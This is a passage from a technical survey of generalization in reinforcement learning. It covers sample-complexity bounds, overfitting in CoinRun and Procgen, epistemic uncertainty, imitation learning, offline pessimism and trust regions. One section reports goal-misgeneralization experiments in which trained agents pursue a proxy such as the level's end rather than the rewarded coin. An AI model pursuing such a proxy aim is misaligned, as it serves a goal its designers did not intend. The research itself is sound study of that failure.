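The simulator helps here because the best action is clearly better than the others. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, show that without such a gap, the number of simulator queries needed can also grow exponentially in d or H, whichever gives the smaller number.

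### Linear transitions, and the price compared with a table

A stronger assumption makes the problem tractable. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in φ(s, a). The expected value of any function of the next state is then also linear in φ(s, a). The learner can work backwards from the last step by regression, and the quantity it fits at each step is linear even if its estimates for later steps are wrong.

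Jin, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for this case in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, sets it beside the rate for tabular learning, which treats every state separately:

tabular: S × A × H³ / ε² episodes

linear: d³ × H⁴ / ε² episodes

Both rates omit logarithmic factors and allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so returns can reach H. If returns are between 0 and 1 instead, the exponent of H falls by two in each. The tabular rate is the best possible. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with simulator access, the tabular upper and lower bounds also agree up to logarithmic factors at every level of accuracy.

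With 20 features and ten decisions, the linear bound is lower than the tabular rate once there are more than 80,000 state-action pairs. Adding states does not change the linear bound. It is 25 times lower than the tabular rate for two million pairs and 80 times higher for 1,000 pairs.

### What the tractable cases have in common

Value functions also allow some of the data reuse that policies lack. Let f be a candidate for Q*. Its Bellman error at (s, a) is f(s, a) minus the sum of the reward and f's highest value in the next state. For Q* itself, the average Bellman error is zero on data from any policy. A learner can therefore run one policy and test every candidate f on the resulting data. A wrong candidate may still pass because its errors lie in states this policy does not visit.

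*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) measures how many different policies such a test needs. For each step, it defines a table with a row for each policy that could collect data and a column for each candidate f. Each entry is f's average Bellman error at that step when the row's policy chooses the earlier actions and f chooses the current one. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by adding and scaling, and the Bellman rank M is the highest rank among these tables.

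The learning method always picks the candidate with the highest predicted return among those that have passed every test so far, and runs that candidate's greedy policy. The predicted return minus the actual return is exactly the sum of the candidate's average Bellman errors over the H steps. If the two returns are equal, the policy is optimal, because Q* is still among the candidates and its predicted return is no higher. If they differ, the candidate has an average Bellman error on the new data that it did not have on the earlier data, so the new data's row cannot be a linear combination of the earlier rows. Leaving sampling error aside, this can happen at most M times for each of the H steps. Because the tests replace only one action at a time, the importance weights introduce a factor of A instead of A^H.

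The rank is at most S for a tabular problem with S states and at most d for a linear Markov decision process with d features. For a robot with a camera, it is at most the number of hidden states, however many different images the camera can produce.

Two later conditions extend the idea. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) allows other measures of error that can be written as inner products of a vector for the candidate and a vector for the data-collecting policy. This covers the case where both Q* and the optimal value of each state are linear. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) replaces the rank with the length of the longest sequence of data distributions in which each one can reveal an error that was nearly undetectable on all the earlier ones. It does not require linear structure, and Steier describes it as the broadest of these conditions.

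### Which assumptions can a designer check?

Any set of candidate value functions gives a policy class of the same size, since each function defines a policy that picks the action it values most. The reverse does not hold, so bounds based on Π alone assume less. A good policy can also be much simpler than its value function. "Stop at a red light" is a short rule, but the expected arrival time from a junction depends on the traffic in the whole town. However, bounds based on Π alone depend on the spanning capacity, which is exponential for the policy classes that people use in practice.

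The value-based guarantees avoid that problem if the candidates include Q*, but some, including the main one for the Bellman-eluder dimension, also require Bellman completeness: for any candidate f, the function that gives the expected value of the reward plus f's highest value in the next state must also be a candidate. Li notes that adding a single function can break completeness, because the set may not contain the result of updating that function. A designer who switches to a larger network may therefore lose the guarantee, whereas in supervised learning a larger class always contains a predictor at least as good as before.

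A small violation of its assumptions can make a guarantee inapplicable. In the example with six million actions, the optimal value of a state is also linear, except at the state that would follow action c. No episode enters that state, because c ends the episode, but this one exception is enough that the guarantee for bilinear classes doesn't apply.

Steier proposes checking linear features by fitting value functions to data from a random policy and testing whether their Bellman errors on new data grow with the horizon. If the errors grow, the features are inadequate. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a random policy visits only some of the states. Steier also warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence.

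## What plays the part of the training set when an agent makes its own data?

A supervised learner's training set exists before learning starts, whereas a reinforcement learner creates its episodes as it learns. But it doesn't create everything in them. In a video game, a designer or a program decides where the walls and enemies are, and the player only decides how to move among them. The level is a context, meaning something that is chosen at random before an episode begins and stays fixed until it ends. Random seeds, a robot's starting position and a language model's prompt are also contexts.

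### Two layers of sampling

Sampling therefore has two layers. First a context c comes from a distribution that has nothing to do with the policy. Then the policy runs in that context and produces an episode, whose distribution depends on both. Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define the generalization gap as the expected difference between two averages:

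J_train(π) = (1/n) × the sum of J_c(π) over the n training contexts

J(π) = the expected value of J_c(π) over all contexts.

The outer layer has the same form as supervised learning, with contexts as the training examples and −J_c(π) as the loss. A context, such as a game level, stays the same whichever policy plays it, so the same sample of contexts can be used to evaluate every policy in a class Π. The number of contexts needed grows only with ln|Π|, as the number of labelled examples does in supervised learning.

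The inner layer has no such reuse, because the learner has to run π in context c to estimate J_c(π).

In many games, the context determines everything except the player's moves. A level in such a game is what Ng and Jordan call a scenario, a fixed draw of the random noise on which a given policy always gets the same result.

### Fresh contexts and reused contexts

If the learner draws new contexts for every update, its current policy cannot have adapted to them, so the average return in these contexts is an unbiased estimate of J(π) for that policy. A supervised learner is in the same position if it goes through its data once and records the loss on each example before training on it. Overfitting arises when the learner reuses contexts, because the policy then depends on the contexts used to score it.

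*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured this with a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. A program builds each level from a random seed, so the experimenters could make as many levels as they liked.

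They trained agents for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. With an unlimited supply of levels, an agent played about two million different ones. With 100 levels and episodes of similar length, it would play each level about 20,000 times. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over five runs.

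| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The relevant sample size is the number of training levels, not the number of steps. With 100 levels, the agents almost always succeed in training but fail in a third of new levels, despite millions of steps of experience. With unlimited levels, the training score can serve as a test score.

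For the deeper network, the gap falls from 32.8 points at 100 levels to 1.8 at 4,000, a factor of 18. A gap proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by a factor of only 6.3. The faster fall is consistent with the theoretical bounds, which limit the gap in the worst case.

The number of contexts needed depends on the task. In a maze game from the same paper, where the agent sees only nearby squares, it scored 99.2% on 16,000 training mazes but 87.5% on new ones. The gap closed with 128,000 training mazes. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) reports that about ten random seeds were enough for Acrobot, a simple task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Five seeds were enough for a simulated arm to learn to throw a ball into a randomly placed box. But when there were five boxes and only one counted, the arm still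 overfitted with 100 seeds.

More contexts can also raise the training score, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is normally harder to fit. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training return was 10.4 with 1,600 levels and 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the agent learns skills on the easier levels that it needs on the harder ones. This matters more for a reinforcement learner than for a classifier, because the agent has to get some way into a hard level before it can learn anything from it.

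### Memorized mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent can memorize. Their agents walked through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative rewards. The highest possible return was 2.1 in every maze. On the simplest mazes, agents with convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of an image, reached 2.1 in training whether they trained on ten mazes or 10,000. Their returns on new mazes were −0.1 after training on ten mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

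The experimenters then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability ½ in the training mazes. Each object kept its sign whenever the same maze came back, so an agent could memorize it, but the signs followed no pattern that could help in a new maze. With 1,000 such mazes, the agents still earned 2.0 in training, but −0.1 in testing. With 10,000, the training return fell to 1.2. This corresponds to the random-label test on CIFAR-10 in the first section. Here too, a bound that depends only on the network and the sample size cannot explain the good results on the regular mazes.

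At the time, researchers often tested agents in the game they had trained on and added randomness to catch memorization. Zhang and colleagues tried two of these techniques on the mazes, starting the agent in a random place and using "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action with probability 0.25. Adding them during training improved test returns only slightly. They also failed to expose overfitting when used to check trained agents, since agents that did badly in new mazes kept high scores in the old ones. Both techniques vary the episodes within a maze without adding mazes, so they enlarge the inner sample but not the outer one. Checking whether an agent has memorized its training contexts therefore requires testing it in new ones.

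*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the CoinRun approach to a set of 16 games called the Procgen Benchmark. In almost all of the games, agents overfitted small training sets, and they needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks generalized better, as in CoinRun.

The paper also describes agents that always played the same levels in the same order, much as agents in older Atari benchmarks did. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the experimenters shuffled the order and used other levels, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game.

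These scores come from the methods of 2018 and 2019, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps between training and test scores for PPO in all 16 Procgen games. The usual Procgen protocol is to train on 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones.

### Intrinsic or external error?

Wang and colleagues divide the gap between training and testing into two parts. Let π̂ be the trained policy, J(π̂) its expected return in the training environment, and J′(π̂) its expected return in the test environment. Then

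| average training return − J′(π̂) | ≤ | average training return − J(π̂) | + | J(π̂) − J′(π̂) |.

The first term on the right is the intrinsic error from a finite sample, and the second is the external error from a changed environment. D_π moves during training because the policy changes, not the environment, so this movement is not an external error.

Wang and colleagues cite the maze experiments as an example of intrinsic error, but they describe the error in CoinRun as mostly external because the numbers of training and test levels differ. Yet the two experiments have the same design. A random seed determines each maze or level, and the training and test seeds come from the same distribution.

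The disagreement is about whether the environment is the set of 500 training levels or the program that generates levels. In the first case, new levels are a changed environment and the error is external. In the second, the 500 levels are a sample from the environment and the error is intrinsic. Irpan and Song remark that the line between randomness within an environment and differences between environments may be subjective, but they treat separate training and test seeds as a sampling problem.

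That seems the better choice here because it lets us predict the effect of adding levels. Intrinsic error shrinks as the learner draws more contexts from the training distribution, but external error remains. In CoinRun the gap nearly vanishes at 16,000 levels, so almost all of it was intrinsic error.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, also cite work by Cobbe as an example of out-of-distribution generalization, but they ask that reports of robustness specify which component changed: the starting states, the observations, the transitions, the rewards, or the way the agent carries out its policy. No method was best for every kind of change, either in the benchmark results they review or in their own grid-world experiments. A small generalization gap on new levels from the same generator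 is therefore weak evidence that an agent would handle, say, a change in the game's physics.

### A state that only the learner cannot see

Even without external error, having few contexts causes a difficulty that ordinary classification does not have. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a guessing game. Each context is a small picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten categories, and the agent has to name the picture's category. It gets a reward of −1 for each wrong guess and keeps guessing for the same picture until it is right, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

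The picture determines the category in this game, so nothing is hidden. The optimal policy names the right category on the first guess, and an agent can learn to do this for all its training pictures. On a new picture, it may be uncertain. Suppose that, given everything the agent could have learned from its training set, the right answer is "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with 0.3 and "dress" with 0.1. The table compares three strategies when the game allows one guess and when it allows twenty.

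| Strategy | Expected return, one guess | Expected return, up to twenty guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | −0.4 | −8.0 |
| Guess at random every time, without remembering earlier guesses | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.4 | −0.5 |

With one guess, the game is ordinary classification, and the agent does best by naming the most likely category, however unsure it is. With more guesses, always naming that category is the worst of the three policies, because in 40% of cases the agent repeats a wrong answer until time runs out. An agent that guesses the categories from most to least likely loses one point if the answer is "coat" and two if it is "dress", for an average loss of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 points.

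The random strategy in the table uses the probabilities that minimize the expected number of wrong guesses for an agent without memory. If the agent says the right category with probability q each time, it makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average. The average of this number over the three possible answers is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes them about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

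If an agent labels every training picture correctly on its first guess, its training return does not depend on what it would do after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and it learned to repeat its first answer. Two other versions had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One worked down the list of possible answers, and the other guessed at random after its first mistake.

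Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem implicit partial observability. Many environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and in the guessing game each of them corresponds to a different way of assigning categories to new pictures. The paper defines a problem called the epistemic POMDP, in which one of these environments is drawn at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that reflect the training evidence, and the agent isn't told which. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from lack of data.) If the agent's initial beliefs about possible environments are correct, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in testing. Good policies for hidden-state problems generally need memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about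 the hidden state. In the guessing game, a wrong guess rules out every environment in which that guess would have been right.

The best action at test time may not even be optimal in any single environment. In another example from the paper, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map at the entrance or peek through the windows of the enclosures. Peeking succeeds 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map correctly, so peeking is never the better choice. If it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, peeking is better, although reading the map correctly would be better still in each zoo.

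A context can also be hidden in the ordinary sense that the agent's observations don't reveal it. Irpan and Song consider a simulated robot that sees the positions and velocities of its joints while the experimenter varies gravity. The same observation then calls for different actions under weak and strong gravity, so a policy without memory can't be optimal for both, however much it is trained. They recommend that a benchmark have one policy that is optimal in all its contexts. The guessing game and the zoo each have such a policy, but the learner has too few contexts to find it, and more training contexts would solve that problem.

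### Does exploring more in training help?

An agent makes mistakes in a new level that it no longer makes in its training levels, and each mistake can take it into a situation it rarely met in training. Exploring more widely during training gives it practice in such situations, which is a reason to expect better results in new levels even when exploration no longer improves the training return.

Cobbe and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun and either replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones or gave them a larger bonus for varying their choices. Each change improved scores on new levels more than any method they borrowed from supervised learning, such as dropout, weight penalties or altered images.

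This seems to conflict with the maze results, where sticky actions and random starts helped only a little. Sticky actions may have helped less because they move the agent only slightly off its path, whereas frequent random actions take it to places where it has to recover. The games and networks also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Memorization can also happen when observations contain almost nothing about the context. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), an agent with memory moved through mazes in which it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It trained on 128 mazes and memorized routes through them. On new mazes, it never did better than the random policy it started with. A method of searching would help in a new hidden maze, but in a maze the agent already knows, searching only delays the reward.

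Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere can do arbitrarily worse than the best test policy, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is. It should walk straight to the exit of a maze that looks familiar, but try different paths in one that doesn't.

Their method, LEEP, estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement among four policies, each trained on its own random resample of the training levels. With 200 levels, a resample contains about 126 different ones. To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability any of them gives each action and rescales these to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. If all four go left with probability 0.9, so does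 the combined policy. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one.

With 200 training levels, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained separately, without LEEP's penalty, also did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several policies explains only part of the benefit.

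### What a fixed reward leaves open

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is fixed, but the agent learns only from the rewards it receives in its training contexts. If two aims lead to the same rewards in every training context, we cannot tell from the training return which one the agent has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to test this. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same return. After training, they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

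*CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication with 100,000 training levels. With randomly placed coins, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, often just because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran past coins it could have collected.

In the earlier experiments, 16,000 training levels were enough to nearly eliminate the gap on new levels from the same generator. More levels of that kind cannot fix the present problem, and neither can more exploration within them, because the coin is at the end of every one. The error here is external in Wang and colleagues' sense.

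Langosco and colleagues made the wall behind the coin passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall, which would also have explained its behaviour. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a critic, which predicts the return from each state. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and its critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

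In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The experimenters then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards are equally consistent with looking for lines or for yellow things, so they do not determine which choice is correct.

The two aims need not match perfectly in training. In a game with keys and chests, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for each key. When the experimenters instead provided two keys for each chest, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

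Classifiers can fail in a similar way, for instance by relying on a photograph's background. Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning one can distinguish a loss of ability from a wrong aim. They compare the probability of an episode if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorized its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

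Varying the right feature in training can correct the goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. It had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. In each case the experimenters knew which two features to separate because they had created the confusion between them.

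## What goes wrong when a fixed sample meets a changing policy?

Collecting new episodes and human judgements is expensive, so developers often train policies on existing data. A driving policy may imitate recordings of a human driver or learn from the logs of an older policy. A language model may be trained to maximize the score of a reward model, which developers trained on people's judgements of earlier answers. The supervised methods of the first section can make the average error on the existing data small, but the error can be much larger on the episodes that the trained policy produces.

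### Imitation and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as classification, with the states in the expert's recorded episodes as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Suppose the cloned policy chooses a different action from a deterministic expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states. An image classifier with this error rate would make Hε mistakes on average over H separate photographs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that in a task with H successive decisions, the average number of mistakes can grow with H² instead.

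To see why, suppose the cost of each step is at most 1, and let ε_h be the probability that the learner makes a mistake at step h in the expert's states. The ε_h add up to Hε. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states the expert would have visited, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step h is at most ε_h. After that, the learner may be in states it has never seen, and at worst it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most H steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most the sum of ε_h × H, which is H²ε.

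Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step of an episode of H = 100 steps. If a mistake ruins the rest of the episode, step h is lost when the learner has made a mistake at or before it, which has probability 1 − 0.999^h. Summing over the 100 steps gives an average loss of 4.9 steps. If the learner recovers at once, only one step is lost per mistake, and the average loss is 0.1 steps. With H = 200, the average losses are 18.8 and 0.2 steps.

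The bound for 100 steps is 10, about twice the 4.9 in this example. A policy with the same average error of 0.001 can reach the bound if it goes wrong at the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. If that first mistake ruins the episode, the policy loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a similar result by Kääriäinen about predicting sequences. The predictor learns to produce each output from the correct previous one, but must use its own previous output when it runs alone. The formula they quote gives about 4.7 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100 for an error rate of 0.001.

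### Labels for the learner's own states

A mistake can lose the reward from one step or from a whole episode, depending partly on the task. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that, over an episode of H steps, a policy that errs in a fraction ε of the states it visits itself loses at most uHε in reward compared with the expert. If an expert can steer a drifting car back within a few steps, u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as H, and better data collection does not improve the bound.

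The learner also has to know how to recover. Behaviour cloning provides few examples of this, because the expert rarely drifts. The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's episodes.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of these states.
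4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. DAgger resembles the bank's repeated retraining in the second section, except that it keeps the data from every round. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any one policy in Π achieves on the states from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that after on the order of uH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uHε_N plus a constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited episodes per round.

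"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller steered the kart based on a small image of the scene, and a human expert provided the labels. With behaviour cloning, recording more expert laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

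In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right in front of obstacles, a position missing from its training data. DAgger's policies got stuck there too at first, but then received labels for that position and learned to get out of it.

DAgger's main drawback is that the expert must be available throughout training to label the states the learner reaches, so a developer who has only recordings cannot use it.

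### When does the horizon stop mattering?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning often does better than the H² bound suggests. They measure the fraction ρ of episodes in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once, rather than the number of wrong actions. If returns lie in a range of length R, the learner's average return is at most Rρ below the expert's, because the expert would also have produced any episode without a disagreement. The value of ρ is the same whether we measure it on the expert's episodes or the learner's, since the two are identical up to the first disagreement.

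If all the policies are deterministic, a short calculation shows why H drops out. A policy with a given ρ agrees with the expert throughout n recorded episodes with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−nρ). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π that fits the recordings perfectly has

ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ = 0.05, ρ is at most 1.7%, regardless of how many decisions each episode contains. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound on how much return the learner loses, 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, when Π also contains policies that choose actions at random. In that case, the learner has to minimize the logarithmic loss, the sum of −ln π(a | s) over the recorded actions. The same loss is used to train language models to predict text.

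The horizon H can still affect how much data is needed, through R or the size of Π. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, R is as large as H. If the learner trains a separate policy for every step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H. The table shows how the number of recorded episodes needed for a fixed loss of return depends on H.

| Expert and policy class | Returns between 0 and 1 | Rewards of up to 1 at every step |
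|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, same policy at all steps | Independent of H | Grows with H |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | Grows with H | Grows with H² |
| Expert that acts partly at random, same policy at all steps | Independent of H | Grows with H² |

These results assume that Π contains the expert. Foster and colleagues also prove, under the same assumption, that no method that queries the expert during training can improve on their bound for all policy classes. DAgger can still help for some classes, for example when the expert's first action is hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step.

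In the experiments, the imitator used the same neural network architecture as the expert, so the assumption held. The tasks included a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, with returns rescaled to the same range at every horizon. The loss of return did not grow with the horizon H, and in BeamRider it fell slightly.

The kart experiment probably violated the assumption, because a linear controller is unlikely to reproduce human steering exactly. If even the best policy in Π errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states, behaviour cloning can still lose on the order of RHε, no matter how many laps the expert records. The two papers are compatible because the horizon matters much less when the learner can copy the expert exactly, but errors that no policy in Π can avoid may still compound.

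### Old advantages, new states

Logs that include rewards allow a learner to aim for a better policy than the one that produced them. To do so, it has to predict what a change in the policy would do. Write V_π(s) for the expected return from state s onwards under π, and Q_π(s, a) for the expected return if the first action is a and π chooses the rest. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is then the gain from taking a once instead of following π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove the performance difference lemma. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, with H decisions and no discounting, it reads

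J(π′) − J(π) = the expected value, over episodes from D_π′, of the sum over h of A_π(s_h, a_h).

The proof uses the fact that, on average, A_π(s_h, a_h) equals the reward plus V_π(s_{h+1}) − V_π(s_h). When we add these terms over an episode, the values of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving the return of π′ minus V_π(s₁). The average of V_π(s₁) is J(π).

The advantages in the lemma are those of the old policy, so the logs can provide estimates of them. But the average is over the states that the new policy visits, and the logs may contain very few of these. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". (With the expert as π and the learner as π′, the lemma also gives Ross and colleagues' bound, since each wrong action costs at most u.)

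A variant of the two-decision drive shows how misleading the logs can be. Suppose turning left also reaches the sign, but only half the time. The old policy turns right with probability 0.1. When it does, it gets past the van nine times in ten, and then always drives on at the amber light and reaches the sign. Under the old policy, a right turn is worth 0.9 and a left turn 0.5, so J(π) is 0.54. The new policy always turns right. But because the logs contain few amber lights, it has learned to handle them badly, and drives on with probability only 0.2. Stopping ends the episode without a reward.

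| Decision | Average advantage of the new policy's choice | Share of old episodes that reach it | Share of new episodes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | +0.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Amber light | −0.80 | 9% | 90% |

Weighting the advantages by the old policy's states predicts a gain of 0.36 − 0.072 = 0.288. Weighting them by the new policy's states predicts a loss of 0.36, since 0.36 − 0.72 = −0.36. The loss is correct, because the new policy's return is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The advantages are exact in both calculations, so the error in the first comes entirely from using the old policy's states.

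### Coverage and pessimism

The amber light comes up ten times as often under the new policy as in the logs. The largest such ratio, over all the states and actions that a policy visits, is its concentrability coefficient C. If a value estimate has an average absolute error of e on the logs, its average absolute error on the policy's states and actions is at most C × e. With C = 10, an error of 0.01 can become 0.1.

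The concentrability coefficient compares only how often each state and action occurs, so unlike the importance weight of a whole episode, it can stay small in long episodes if many routes pass through the same states. The learner then needs a good estimate of the value function, which requires assumptions like those in the fifth section. Steier describes a guarantee for linear value functions in which the number of samples is polynomial in C, the number of features and the horizon. If the target policy visits a state that is missing from the logs, C is infinite, and reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

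Even when a good policy has a small C, a learner that simply picks the highest estimate may choose another policy. Suppose one route succeeded in 70% of 10,000 logged drives, and another succeeded in all four of its drives. The learner would pick the second route because its average is higher. But if the logs contain many rarely tried routes, some will have perfect records by luck, like the coin-tossing predictor in the first section.

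A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every estimate. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.014 for 10,000 drives and 0.68 for four. The adjusted success rates are 0.69 and 0.32, so the learner picks the first route. For tasks with several decisions, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes each step of the value calculation more conservative. In certain settings, this finds approximately the best policy within the states and actions the logs cover, without assuming in advance that coverage is good.

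A pessimistic learner can miss improvements. If the second route really succeeds 90% of the time, a pessimistic learner that cannot collect more data will never discover this. Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. If coverage is poor, the developer should report a range for the policy's return and wait for more data before deploying it.

### Why trust regions keep each step small

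If a learner can collect new episodes, it can instead change the policy slightly, gather fresh data and repeat. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, estimate the effect of a change by averaging the old policy's advantages over the states that policy visits, as in the misleading prediction above. The resulting estimate of the new policy's return, L(π′), has the same value and gradient as J at π′ = π, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J.

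How small is small enough? For discounted rewards, they prove that

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [4γA_max/(1 − γ)²] × the largest value of KL(π‖π′) in any state,

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. Roughly speaking, L goes wrong only if π′ departs from π twice in an episode, first to reach an unfamiliar state and then to act differently there. If π′ departs from π with probability α at each decision, the potential gain is of order α, but the error in L is only of order α². Small changes are therefore relatively safe.

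The bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the factor in brackets is 39,600. To keep the penalty below 0.1, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability could raise the probability of one action only from 50% to about 50.1%. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. A limit of 0.01 would allow an increase from 50% to 57%. This is more practical, but the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, because the average hardly reflects states that the old policy rarely reaches, such as the amber light in the example above, which occurs in only 9% of the old episodes.

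PPO, the method used in the CoinRun experiments, clips the importance weights of individual actions, which removes the incentive to change them further. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping does not define a formal trust region, and that an update can end up arbitrarily far outside the intended range. Training language models on tasks with checkable answers relies on the same idea. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the bound uses the largest KL divergence over prompts instead of over states.

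Each step requires new episodes, which may be uninformative even when the steps are small. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states where gradient steps, however small, reduce the time spent in one state from 20% to as little as 0.00001%. Further improvement requires experience in that state, so the policy's return stays almost flat for a very long time.

### A frozen reward with its own training set

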